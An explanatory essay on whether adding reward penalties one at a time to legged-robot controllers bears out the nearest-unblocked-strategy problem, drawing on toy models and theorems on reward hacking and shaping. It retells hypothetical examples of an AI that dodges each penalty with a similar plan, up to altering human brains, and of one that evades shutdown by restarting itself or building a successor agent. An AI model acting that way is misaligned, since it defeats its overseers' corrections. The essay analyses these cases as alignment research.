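# Adding penalties one by one to robot reward functions, as evidence on the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem

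## Robot rewards, penalty terms and the nearest-unblocked-strategy claim

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a formula called the reward function scores each moment of its behavior, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to raise the total score. Roboticists use it to train controllers that make machines walk, climb stairs and handle objects. The reward function rarely captures everything its designer wants, so a robot can score well while dragging its feet or scraping its shins along the floor. Designers usually respond by subtracting reward for the unwanted behavior and training again.

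People who write about AI safety tend to distrust the practice of adding a penalty for each unwanted behavior. They argue that after each new penalty, the learning algorithm will find a similar behavior that the penalty doesn't cover, which they call the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem. The argument began as a thought experiment about very capable future AI. Robot training provides real cases, because engineers have added penalties to robot rewards for years and some have recorded what the robot did next.

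### How a walking policy comes out of a weighted sum

The trained controller is called the *policy*. It is a function, now a neural network, that takes what the robot senses (joint angles, body tilt, the speed it should be going) and determines what its joints do next. The *optimizer* is the learning algorithm, together with its compute and training time, that searches for a policy with high total reward. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard objective, which is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over a run.

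Most of the search happens in simulation because learning takes an enormous number of trials and real robots break when they fall. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) ran thousands of copies of a four-legged robot at once on a single graphics card. Each copy tries to follow a commanded speed and starts over when it falls. The optimizer gathers a short stretch of experience from all the copies, shifts the network toward actions that brought more reward than expected, and repeats. They stopped after 1,500 updates. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and about twenty for rough terrain, and the physical robot then walked using the resulting policies.

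The reward is nearly always a weighted sum. Each *reward term* measures one thing, and its weight sets how much that thing counts. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a paper on training legged robots, lists weights for three small quadrupeds made by the company Unitree, and three of its terms are enough to show the idea:

$$r = 1.5\,e^{-\|c-v\|^2/0.25} \;-\; 2.0\,v_z^2 \;-\; 0.0002\,\|\tau\|^2$$

Here *c* is the commanded horizontal velocity, *v* the actual one, *v_z* the vertical speed of the body and *τ* the torques at the joints. The tracking term is at most 1.5, when the robot matches the command exactly. The other two are *penalties*, terms that subtract reward. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the command is one metre per second and the robot trots at exactly that speed, with its body moving vertically at 0.3 metres per second and ten newton-metres of torque at each of twelve joints. It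 earns 1.5 for tracking, loses 0.18 for vertical motion and 0.24 for torque, and ends up with 1.08. If its vertical speed doubled, it would end up with 0.54. A robot that stands still earns about 0.03 for tracking and still loses reward for the torque that holds it up. The optimizer therefore favors moving over standing, and smooth, low-torque movement over other movement.

None of these three terms covers gait, feet or which parts of the leg may touch the ground. The optimizer treats two ways of moving with the same score as equally good, however different they look to a person. Designers therefore add terms aimed at particular faults. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) uses separate terms for its humanoids against shuffling, sliding feet and an overly wide stance. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) takes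 three terms for a one-legged hopper from a standard benchmark and adds a fourth to prevent "back knee locomotion".

*Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) penalizes the absolute value of a robot's mechanical work, because with a signed value the policy could learn to earn positive reward by exploiting errors in the simulated contact forces. That would be *reward hacking*, or earning high reward through behavior the designer did not want.

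A *patch* here is a change to the reward made to suppress an observed, unwanted behavior. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) contains two clear examples. In earlier training attempts, the policy had driven joints to their limits for a single timestep, so the designers put a large weight on a joint-limit penalty. The quadruped had also scraped its calves on the ground when walking backwards, so they added penalties for thigh and calf contact.

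Not every penalty is added to fix a bad behavior that someone has observed. *Shape Your Body* (2026) trains on a reward with 23 terms, 19 of them penalties, but its penalties on vertical speed, body rotation and joint velocity are standard. Ha and colleagues list such penalties in a table for general use, while conceding that no general rules exist for choosing terms. The number of penalties in a reward is therefore weak evidence of how many rounds of repair came before it. Counting those rounds requires a *patch history*, an ordered record of the behaviors seen, the changes made and the behaviors seen next.

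### The argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founding writers on AI alignment, set out the general worry in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory site Arbital. In his example, a decision criterion ranks some behavior X highest, but the designers dislike X and add a penalty P that they believe covers it. The best remaining option may then be X', the behavior most similar to X that does not trigger P.

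X ranked highest because some feature of it scored well, and similar strategies probably share that feature. The penalty lowers X's rank without changing how that feature is scored, so the argument doesn't depend on the machine being malicious. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a later forum post, gives the example of a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. After its owner forbids breaking white vases, it breaks a blue one, then a red one, as the owner adds each color to the list of forbidden ones.

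In Arbital's example, programmers give an AI the goal of producing human happiness, and at first it tells jokes and carries out the garbage for landladies. As it grows more capable, it comes up with the idea of giving people heroin. The programmers penalize that, so it switches to cocaine, and then to inventing a new drug that isn't on any list. They penalize all forced drugging, and it plans to get the drugging done by an external machine, then by paid humans, then through an advertising campaign. After one more penalty, the AI goes back to carrying out garbage. The problem seems solved until the AI, now too capable for anyone to edit against its will, notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

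The entry attaches three preconditions to the prediction, and a walking robot meets them unevenly.

The nearest-unblocked-strategy claim applies only if the system chooses actions by their consequences, or runs some other search in which blocking X leads to an X' that satisfies the same criterion. Reinforcement learning qualifies because the optimizer keeps whatever behavior raises the sum of the reward and penalty terms.

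The domain must be rich, meaning that nobody can be sure of having described all the relevant neighbors of X. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because a player who wants to avoid the center square can check every other square and confirm that none is equivalent to it. Controlling a simulated quadruped is clearly rich, because the robot has a dozen joints and receives new commands fifty times a second, and the simulator's contact physics is imperfect.

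The nearest-unblocked-strategy problem also requires that designers lack an exact specification of what they value. Chess programmers have one, because the rules define a win, so they do not have to keep patching their definition of a good position. Robot designers have only a partial one. They can specify "follow the commanded speed" exactly, but not "walk in a way we would be happy to see on an expensive machine", and Rudin and colleagues added a term for longer steps partly because the result looked better. Still, a person watching a video of a gait can usually tell whether it is acceptable, while almost nobody could tell whether a plan for human happiness is.

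Robots are an easy test for patching because the designer knows a good result on sight. If patching fails even here, that is evidence against patching in general, but much of any success may be due to how narrow the task is.

### Three claims that usually travel together

People who cite the problem tend to assert several things at once, and a robot record can support one of them while contradicting another.

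The weakest version of the nearest-unblocked-strategy claim is that after the designer penalizes one unwanted behavior and retrains the system, another appears. A stronger version adds that the new behavior resembles the blocked one and differs only enough to escape the penalty, such as cocaine in place of heroin or a blue vase in place of a white one. The strongest version is that the problem returns whenever the system gains new options, even if the last patch seemed to have worked.

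The unwanted behavior that follows a penalty need not resemble the one it replaced. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on combining penalties with rewards for finishing a task, describes an "inaction trap" in which the policy drifts into behavior that triggers no penalty and accomplishes nothing. When its experiments kept the penalty but removed the outcome reward, success fell to zero on every random seed. If a robot freezes after its designer penalizes stumbling, the designer has a new problem, but freezing is not similar to stumbling and does not earn the same reward. The term *displacement* is best reserved for cases where a penalty suppresses its target and the optimizer settles on another unwanted behavior that earns the same reward, because otherwise every disappointing training run would count as evidence for the nearest-unblocked-strategy claim.

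Resemblance also depends on how well somebody wrote the patch. One commenter under the vase post objected that a child scolded for breaking a white vase does not conclude that breaking other vases is allowed, and that people who patch real systems know them well enough to write something at least semi-general. The objection has some merit. A penalty on calf contact covers every scrape of the calf, forwards or backwards, on any terrain, because it is defined by a physical quantity rather than a particular incident. The post proposed that the machine should infer the general rule from a list of specific patches (its author later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post). A hand-written robot reward involves no such inference. Each penalty term subtracts reward only for what it measures, so any generalizing has to come from the engineer's choice of measurement.

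The entry states the claim about new options in symbols. On round *i*, the AI's preferences *U_i* have their best reachable outcome at *X_i*, which the humans reject. They add a penalty *P_i*, which produces new preferences *U_{i+1}*, and the AI's best policy settles at a state *X_i\** that seems acceptable. *U_{i+1}* leads to a new bad optimum *X_{i+1}*, close to the old one and just outside what *P_i* penalizes, only after the policy space expands again.

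So on the theory's own account, the patches work for a while. The happiness story mixes two patterns. In the middle of the story, the external machine, the paid humans and the advertising campaign follow directly on the previous penalty, with no stated gain in capability, which is displacement under fixed conditions. At the beginning and end, heroin, cocaine, the unlisted drug and the final brain alteration each appear after the AI has become more capable. These depend on *option expansion*, a change that lets the optimizer find behaviors it could not reach before. For a robot, that could be longer training, a stronger algorithm or a new environment.

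The most common successful outcome in the robot evidence is *convergence*, in which the designer accepts the trained behavior and needs no further patch for a stated robot, task, optimizer and test. Convergence after two or three rounds is evidence against the idea that every penalty promptly produces a new misbehavior. It does not refute the claim about new options, because that claim also predicts periods without new misbehavior. Testing that claim requires training again on a reward that has already converged, with more options available.

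If the theory's defenders never say how large an expansion should bring the problem back, they can also explain away any run of successes by pointing to the next, larger expansion. A fair test fixes the size of the expansion beforehand.

### Patch resistance, and whether anyone would build such a thing

Yudkowsky treats the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem as an instance of patch resistance. Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls a difficulty *patch-resistant* if most simple fixes will fail to resolve it and will only make it reappear elsewhere, though it may still be solvable. The entry traces patch resistance to two sources, which apply to robots very differently.

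One source of the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem is convergent instrumental strategies, which are means so useful that agents with almost any goal would adopt them. Avoiding shutdown is an example. Suppose designers penalize an AI for deleting its shutdown code, so it writes a function that restarts it afterwards. They then penalize running after shutdown, and it builds a separate agent to carry on the work. A robot policy that maps joint angles to joint targets does nothing comparable, so the history of patches to robot reward functions should not count as evidence about this source either way.

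The other source is the complexity of what the designers want. Their intended concept has many independent parts, so a simple formula will have its maximum in the wrong place, and correcting one part does not correct the others. Robotics does have a small-scale version of this. "Natural walking" includes foot clearance, symmetry, posture, softness of contact and more, and a penalty on one of these does not stop the optimizer from doing badly on the rest.

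The same entry gives a historical example in which endless patching proved avoidable. Early AI researchers who used formal logic to represent how burglars and earthquakes set off alarms had to keep adding special cases. Bayesian networks, which represent causes directly, handle the same inferences compactly. On this view, the need for endless patches is a sign that the representation is the wrong kind and should be replaced. *Nearest unblocked strategy* similarly recommends limiting an AI to positively approved strategies rather than allowing every conceivable strategy except those on a blacklist.

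In the discussion under that entry, a commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses only as Paul raises a different kind of objection. He is almost certainly Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for work on designs that do not pursue an explicitly written goal. Christiano read the reasoning, which he did not dispute, as a *reductio* of one approach to building AI, and he expected that reasonable people would mostly explore workable designs. He wrote that a system that maximizes X while an ad hoc penalty rules out some of the bad solutions "looks totally doomed", and it seemed unlikely to him that anyone would ever build one. He was not sure that he and Yudkowsky really disagreed.

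Yudkowsky thought he and Christiano disagreed about whether advanced agents will maximize anything over a rich space. Christiano's alternative was an agent that acts on what its overseers would approve of. Yudkowsky bet that such agents would end up maximizing too, once somebody spelled out their architecture. He also said he would edit the entry to say that the problem arises from consequentialist choice, or bounded maximizing, in a rich domain where nobody can hardcode the values precisely. This is much the same point as the three preconditions.

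Christiano's remark has not held up as a forecast about engineering in general. Robot designers routinely build systems of this form. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) applies the same approach outside robotics, to models that score text according to human preferences. A language model maintains a list of penalties against reward hacking and checks each new candidate against the existing ones. Its instructions require a short list without overlaps, since overlapping penalties would punish one behavior several times.

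But Christiano was talking about advanced AI that has to be safe, and a quadruped with a calf-contact penalty is not a counterexample to that. Some roboticists share his dislike of long lists, for practical reasons. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) complain that humanoid rewards often have more than twenty terms, which makes them hard to tune and makes training brittle. They add a term only when they need it, and report that fewer than ten were enough for robust walking on two humanoids with three optimizers. Their reward is still a sum of tracking rewards and penalties.

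Robot records can show directly what happens when a designer penalizes an observed behavior and retrains the same robot on the same task with the same optimizer. They can show whether another unwanted behavior replaces the first, whether it resembles the old one, and how many rounds pass before the designer is satisfied. Yudkowsky worried about whether a patched objective will still work once a far more capable system finds options its designers never thought of. Robots can offer only indirect evidence on that question, and most of it has to come from the few cases in which somebody gave the optimizer more freedom after the patching had stopped.

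## What one added penalty does to the best behavior

Suppose a designer commands a two-legged robot to move at one metre per second and wants it to walk. The robot can only hop, shuffle, walk or stand still. The designer's reward function scores a run of hopping at 12, shuffling at 11, walking at 10 and standing still at 4. Real robots have hopped when their designers wanted them to walk, but these scores are made up, and so is the optimizer, which always finds the behavior with the highest total.

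The optimizer picks hopping. The designer subtracts 3 points for hopping and retrains, and the optimizer picks shuffling. The designer then subtracts 3 points for shuffling as well, and the optimizer picks walking.

| | No penalty | 3 off hopping | 3 off shuffling too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Shuffling | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Walking | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standing still | 4 | 4 | 4 |
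| Winner | Hopping | Shuffling | Walking |

Penalizing hopping led the robot to shuffle instead, because shuffling earns the same reward for following the command. Adding a penalty for shuffling led it to walk, as intended. Standing still is also unwanted, but it never needed a penalty because it already scored lower than walking.

In this model, the designer needs one patch for each unwanted behavior that initially scores higher than walking, the intended behavior. The designer stops once walking scores highest. Until then, each round's patch lowers the top-scoring behavior below walking and leaves the other scores unchanged, so one fewer unwanted behavior outscores walking.

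If two bad behaviors score higher than walking, penalizing the first leads the robot to the second, and penalizing the second leads it to walk. The replacements would seem endless to a designer facing two hundred such behaviors. So people who disagree about patching may agree about the mechanism and differ only in how many bad behaviors they think outscore the good one.

In the model, shuffling came next only because it had the second-highest score, and it would have come next even if it had looked nothing like hopping. The nearest-unblocked-strategy claim needs the further assumption that behaviors that look alike also score alike.

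### How large a penalty has to be

Hopping scores 1 point more than shuffling and 2 more than walking, so a penalty on hopping must exceed 1 point to put it below shuffling and 2 points to put it below walking. If the designer subtracts only 0.5, hopping still scores highest, at 11.5, and retraining changes nothing.

A penalty of 1.5 on hopping is more misleading. Hopping falls to 10.5, so shuffling scores highest, and the designer takes 3 points off shuffling. Hopping then comes back, because its 10.5 beats walking's 10. The patch history would be hop, shuffle, hop, as if the designer were going in circles, when the only mistake was setting the hopping penalty about half a point too low.

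Real penalties are rarely flat amounts. The usual penalty on vertical motion is quadratic, so a hop with half the vertical speed of a full hop loses 0.75 points instead of 3. If this lower hop earned 12 points before the penalty, it would score 11.25 after it and beat shuffling. Here the replacement does resemble the penalized behavior, which makes it about as clear an example of a nearest unblocked strategy as a toy model can give. Doubling the penalty's weight would favor an even lower hop. Whether that is displacement or progress depends on whether the designer minds small hops as much as big ones.

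### One penalty for several behaviors, and what it costs the walk

A designer might instead penalize the energy that the joints use. Say that each unit of weight on this penalty takes 3 points from hopping, 2 from shuffling, 1 from walking and nothing from standing still. With weight *w* the scores are

$$\text{hop } 12-3w,\qquad \text{shuffle } 11-2w,\qquad \text{walk } 10-w,\qquad \text{stand } 4.$$

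Hopping scores highest when the penalty's weight is below 1, and all three gaits tie at 9 points when it is exactly 1. Between 1 and 6, walking scores highest, so one penalty is enough to deal with both unwanted gaits. The number of bad behaviors that originally outscored walking is therefore only an upper limit on the number of penalties needed. Above 6, the robot stands still. At a weight of 7, walking scores 3 and standing scores 4.

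The range of workable weights depends on how well the penalized quantity separates good behavior from bad. If each unit of weight took 1.8 points from walking instead of 1, walking would beat shuffling only above a weight of 5 and standing still only below about 3.3, so no weight would make the robot walk. As the designer raised the weight, the robot would go from hopping to shuffling to standing still. The remedy would be to penalize a different quantity.

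Small penalties can add up to the same result. After the two narrow patches in the table, walking scores 10. Thirteen more terms that each subtracted half a point from every gait would lower its score to 3.5, and standing still would score highest, although no single term looked excessive.

Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, describes a case of too much negative reward. A coworker was training an agent to navigate a room. The episode ended if the agent walked out of bounds, with no penalty for doing so. Negative reward was plentiful and positive reward was too hard to get, so the final policy ended episodes early because a quick finish at 0 was better than a long run that risked negative reward.

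Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent loses 0.1 points per step for 200 steps and reaches a goal worth 10 points in one attempt out of twenty. Staying in the room then averages −19.5 points, while walking out after five steps loses only 0.5. A penalty for leaving might have kept the agent inside, but the agent could easily have settled on whatever behavior in the room lost the fewest points.

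Irpan calls this a secondhand account and had seen no video of it. He also does not say whether his coworker had added the negative rewards one by one to suppress earlier faults. The story is a fair illustration of over-penalizing, but it does not document a series of penalties added in response to successive faults.

### A new behavior that scores 13

In the earlier example with two narrow patches, walking scores highest, at 10. Longer training now lets the optimizer find a fifth behavior, skidding forward on vibrating feet, which scores 13, so the designer needs a third patch. If skidding had scored 9.5, nobody would have noticed it. Option expansion reopens the problem only when it adds a behavior that outscores the intended one.

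The penalties on hopping and shuffling don't discourage skidding, but the energy penalty might. At a weight of 2, walking scores 8 points, and skidding would score less than that if it lost more than 2.5 points per unit of weight. A broad penalty can therefore discourage behaviors that nobody has seen yet, if they happen to do badly on the quantity it measures.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) cites a real jump of this kind. Better optimization of HalfCheetah, a standard simulated runner, produced a cartwheel that outscored earlier behavior by so much that it broke the simulator.

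### When the reward leaves something out

The scores so far have been assumed. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general account of why the wrong behavior scores highest. In its model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always wants more of each. The robot's objective is a *proxy*, a stand-in for what the person wants, and it includes only *J* of the attributes, with *J* less than *L*. A constraint prevents all the attributes from rising together. In a walking robot, for example, speed, soft footfalls and motor life might compete for a limited supply of torque.

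They prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Suppose the proxy includes speed but not soft footfalls, and the footfalls are still softer than they have to be. The robot could then score higher by giving up a little softness and using the freed torque for speed, so optimization had not settled.

A further theorem gives two conditions under which fully optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually leaves the person in a state worth less than *u* to them, however low *u* is. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable (formally, that the set of possible states worth at least *u* to the person is compact, for every *u*). The second is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

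The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those worth at least *u*. From there the robot can raise the proxy score further by trading a little of an omitted attribute for a little more of a mentioned one. The highest proxy scores therefore lie among states worth less than *u*, and a robot that keeps optimizing has to end up there.

If a patch adds one missing attribute to the objective, *J* rises by one and the theorem still applies, until the objective includes every attribute. This is much more pessimistic than the four-behavior model, in which each patch removes one fault for good. But the theorem requires an omitted attribute that can fall far enough, and a small robot's motors limit how hard it can stamp. It also requires the optimizer to optimize the proxy fully. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a system that recommends content, the person's utility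 rises at first and falls only as optimization of the proxy continues.

### Revising the objective over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, this doesn't help, because the robot could slightly increase an attribute the proxy mentions while greatly reducing one it omits. The only safe choice is therefore to switch the robot off immediately.

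They therefore assume the robot is efficient, meaning it reduces an omitted attribute only when this frees resources for a mentioned one. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility a person gains when a bit more of the limited resource goes into it. If the proxy consists of the *J* most sensitive attributes, any small efficient move that raises the proxy also raises the person's utility, because it shifts resources from attributes the person currently cares about less to ones they care about more. The approximation errors grow with the square of the distance from the starting point, so for small enough moves they are too small to cancel the gain.

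The person then updates the proxy before the robot leaves the region where the guarantee holds, and repeats this process. Utility keeps rising until the top *J* + 1 sensitivities are equal. If the robot can also hold every unmentioned attribute fixed, and the person always picks the most and the least sensitive attributes as the proxy, the process converges to the best possible state. This is because utility can only rise and has a ceiling, and any state with unequal sensitivities can still be improved.

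This theorem does show convergence under repeated revision, but its setting is quite different from patching a robot's reward. It guarantees convergence when the optimizer takes short steps under each objective, each starting where the last one ended, whereas a designer who retrains under each new reward usually runs the optimizer to the end of training. The theorem also assumes that the person knows at every moment what they care about most, but a designer often learns that walking softly matters by hearing the robot stamp.

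*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) studies a loop closer to the engineers'. The method trains a policy on a flawed reward, collects preferences between its runs and those of a reference policy, learns a correction to add to the reward, and trains again. The correction mostly lowers the reward where the original was too high, so it is in effect a learned set of penalties.

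They prove that if a round produces the same policy as the round before, that policy performs at least as well as the reference policy. In that case, the preferences already include comparisons between the policy's runs and the reference runs. The corrected reward agrees with all those preferences, and the policy's runs are optimal under it, so no reference run can have been preferred to one of the policy's runs. The proof assumes that the preferences contain no errors, cover every pair of runs, and depend on how far each run falls short of the best possible play. It also assumes that training finds the optimal policy each time.

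The theorem doesn't imply that the policy ever stops changing. The reference policy is also a low bar, because in one test environment, where the task is to water tomatoes, it waters only some of them. The method beat the reference policy in all four test environments, but none involved a robot, and a simulator generated the preferences.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues separately prove a result about how fast the method improves. If the true value of a run is a linear function of known features, a version of the method with extra exploration has a total shortfall that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. The average shortfall per round then halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. In the proof, the method compares policies that differ most where the data are least informative, so each comparison narrows down the features' unknown weights.

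The guarantee covers a robot designer who has the right reward terms but the wrong weights. The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument is about a designer who has yet to discover that a term is missing, and the guarantee does not extend to that case. It also does not apply to the experiments, which left out the extra exploration because it is intractable in complex environments.

### The right winner under a hackable reward

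After two patches, walking scores 10, hopping 9, shuffling 8 and standing still 4. Suppose the designer prefers shuffling to hopping because hopping breaks hardware. The reward still wrongly ranks hopping above shuffling, but this no longer affects the result because walking scores highest.

Skalse and colleagues would call this reward *hackable*. They define two reward functions as hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. With *J₁* and *J₂* for the two expected totals, this means

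$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Their example is a robot that cleans three rooms, all equally valuable to its owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, that reward and the owner's are an unhackable pair. If it counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

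They prove that unhackable pairs of rewards hardly exist once policies may act at random. In any world with finitely many states and actions, if two rewards are unhackable over all such policies, either they rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same score.

The proof is easiest for policies that can choose a whole course of action at random. It mixes a policy that is best under both rewards with one that is worst under both, in varying proportions. Any other policy ties with some mixture under the first reward and with some mixture under the second. If these mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, which makes the pair hackable. So if the pair is unhackable, the two mixtures are always the same, and both rewards rank all policies alike. For policies that randomize separately in each state, the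 proof relies on total reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions point in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other.

The theorem also holds for the set of policies that score close to the best, so discarding poor policies does not avoid it. It fails for a finite list of policies, such as the four behaviors in the table. There one can gradually change a reward toward another that ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order, and stop when the pair ties, just before the order reverses.

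So penalties will almost never make a robot reward unhackable. But I would be wary of taking this as proof that patching fails, since convergence only requires the right behavior to earn the highest reward.

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The offending pair of behaviors may differ only slightly, as with two walks that each include a hop once in a thousand steps. The pair may also include a behavior that scores badly but that the designer would have been very happy with. Their example is an agent that could have solved climate change while learning to wash dishes, which an optimizer is unlikely to find.

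*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser standard, under which a reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that some base policy visits. A robot reward can easily meet that standard for ordinary walking and still be unreliable for cartwheels, because the base policy never does them.

### Terms that cannot change the winner

Designers also add terms to speed up learning, and these can accidentally make an unwanted behavior score highest. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, uses a bicycle as an example. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To help the learner, the designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. A move forward now gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each loop gains a point and circling forever scores more than reaching the goal. Researchers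 got this result in a more complicated simulation in 1998, when their agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

The slides explain a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, that shows how to avoid this. Assign a number Φ, the *potential*, to every state, and add to each move from state *s* to state *s′* the term

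$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Every policy that was optimal before is still optimal, and no new one becomes optimal. For the bicycle, this means subtracting 3 points for each move away from the goal as well as adding 3 for each move toward it. A loop then loses 2 points, just as it did originally.

The proof uses *Q\*(s,a)*, the best total reward available after taking action *a* in state *s*. On average, it equals the immediate reward plus the discounted best total from the next state. Subtracting Φ(*s*) from both sides and rearranging shows that *Q\** − Φ satisfies the same equation with the extra term *F* included in the reward. So *Q\** − Φ is the best total in the modified problem. Since Φ(*s*) is the same for every action in *s*, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. Klassen points out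 that the same shift applies to the value of any policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

In the four-behavior model, if every run starts in a state with a potential of 3, the term subtracts 3 points from every behavior's score. The scores become 9, 8, 7 and 1, and hopping still scores highest. A potential-based term therefore can't fix the problem when the unwanted behavior really is the best one under the reward. Ng and colleagues also show that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the reward, may make a worse policy optimal unless one knows more about the environment. So a penalty that can correct a bad ranking carries some risk of promoting a different behavior.

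In a particular environment, some changes that are not potential-based also preserve the optimal policies. For example, taking half a point off hopping did not change which behavior was best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterizing all the changes that preserve the optimal policies.

Potential-based terms can still affect learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, such a term produces the same updates as starting the learner with different initial estimates. A good potential directs early exploration toward good states, but according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a terrible one can slow learning and waste exploration. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in learning speed on a humanoid robot.

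### Robot optimizers stop short of the best policy

Most of these results concern the best policy under a reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot eventually reaches or approaches the highest proxy score. Ng and colleagues guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same, which helps little if training never reaches that policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their training may miss the optimal policy. When they trained for longer on their repaired rewards, performance held steady or improved in two environments but eventually got worse in a third, which simulates insulin treatment.

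The hackability theorem does not require policies to be optimal. Skalse and colleagues chose their definition partly because deep reinforcement learning often produces suboptimal policies. However, the theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, while a robot's joint angles vary continuously.

The rule for counting patches can give too high or too low a number if the optimizer doesn't find the highest-scoring behavior. Because the optimizer improves a policy by small changes, it may settle on shuffling without ever trying a hop, and the designer then needs one patch instead of the two that the ranking predicts. Or it may keep standing still, for 4 points, because it never finds the walk that would earn 10. Penalizing hopping won't fix this kind of local optimum, which Irpan considers a much more common problem than reward hacking. The number of patches in a real record therefore depends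 on which behaviors the optimizer found and how long it trained.

Even a weak optimizer can replace a blocked behavior with a similar one. Arbital's example is a very early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If that move is forbidden, the program may well move its queen to the left edge for the same reasons, though neither move is close to the best one.

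Deep reinforcement learning also gives different results from one run to the next, so a robot can learn a different behavior even when the reward function hasn't changed. A designer who penalizes hopping, retrains once and sees shuffling cannot tell whether the penalty caused the change.

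## Telling displacement from other training failures

Shuffling that appears after a penalty on hopping can have several causes. The penalty may have left shuffling as the best way to earn the same reward, which would be displacement. But training may also have missed a walk that would have scored higher, started from unlucky random numbers, or found a fault in the simulator. Another penalty is the right repair for only some of these. Six questions help to tell them apart:

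1. Did the penalized behavior become rarer or milder?
2. Does the designer object to what replaced it?
3. Does the replacement earn the original reward, as the old behavior did?
4. Does it resemble the old behavior?
5. Does it come back under other *seeds*, the numbers that fix a run's random choices?
6. Did anything besides the reward change?

If the robot hops as often after the penalty is added, the penalty was too weak or measured the wrong thing, and there is no displacement. If the designer accepts the new gait, the process of adding penalties has converged. Standing still doesn't count as displacement, because it no longer earns the speed reward. Whether the new gait resembles hopping matters only for the stronger claim that penalties lead to similar behaviors. Checks for the effects of random seeds and other changes come last because they take the most computing, though their results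 can overturn all the earlier conclusions.

### Scoring both behaviors on the same terms

To find out whether hopping fell, the designer has to measure it directly, for example as the share of time both feet are off the ground. The total reward can rise for other reasons while the hopping continues. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, therefore advises logging real task metrics separately from the training reward.

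The old and new policies also need scores on the original reward terms, without the patch, because totals from two different reward functions are not comparable. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) document more than 70 training runs for a four-legged robot, most of them managed by Anthropic's model Claude under human direction. Mean reward rose from around 7 to 116, which they call a roughly sixteenfold increase. Between those runs, Claude also softened penalties, strengthened the tracking reward and added four new terms, so some of the increase comes from changes to the reward function itself. The error in following the commanded speed is comparable across runs. It was 0.29 in the run that scored 116 and 0.263 in the best later run.

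*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) proposes a test for whether a reward encourages a fault. The designer takes a recorded run that contains the fault, removes the fault with as few changes as possible, and scores both versions. If the faulty version scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. A cruder version compares two runs that everyone would rank the same way, such as a car that stays parked and a car that crashes halfway to its destination. Of nine published driving rewards that allowed the calculation, seven scored the crash higher. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) develops a metric from the same idea, which measures how closely a reward's ranking of behaviors matches a person's.

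These tests need no training, but minimal edits are hard to make for a walking robot because changing one footfall changes how the body moves afterwards. A scripted or demonstrated walk is usually a more practical comparison.

### When the optimizer missed something better

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of how behavior can mislead. An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and earns 10 points for reaching the opposite corner, eight steps away. It loses 0.1 points for each step before that, and entering either of two pits ends the episode. The agent normally loses 10 points for entering a pit, but Jueng changed this to a gain of 5. The agent then ended up in a pit on all ten seeds.

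The agent ended in a pit because it had not learned the best policy, though Jueng at first took this for reward hacking. The grid is small enough to calculate the best policy exactly, and that policy goes to the goal. With later rewards discounted, the goal is worth 6.38 points from the start and the pit about 4.0. The pit is only four steps away and ends the episode, so the agent rarely got far enough to learn what the goal was worth. When Jueng raised the pit's reward to 20, the agent again ended in a pit with all ten seeds, but now the best policy did too, for 16.86 points. The best policy switches from the goal to a pit when the pit's reward passes about 7.8.

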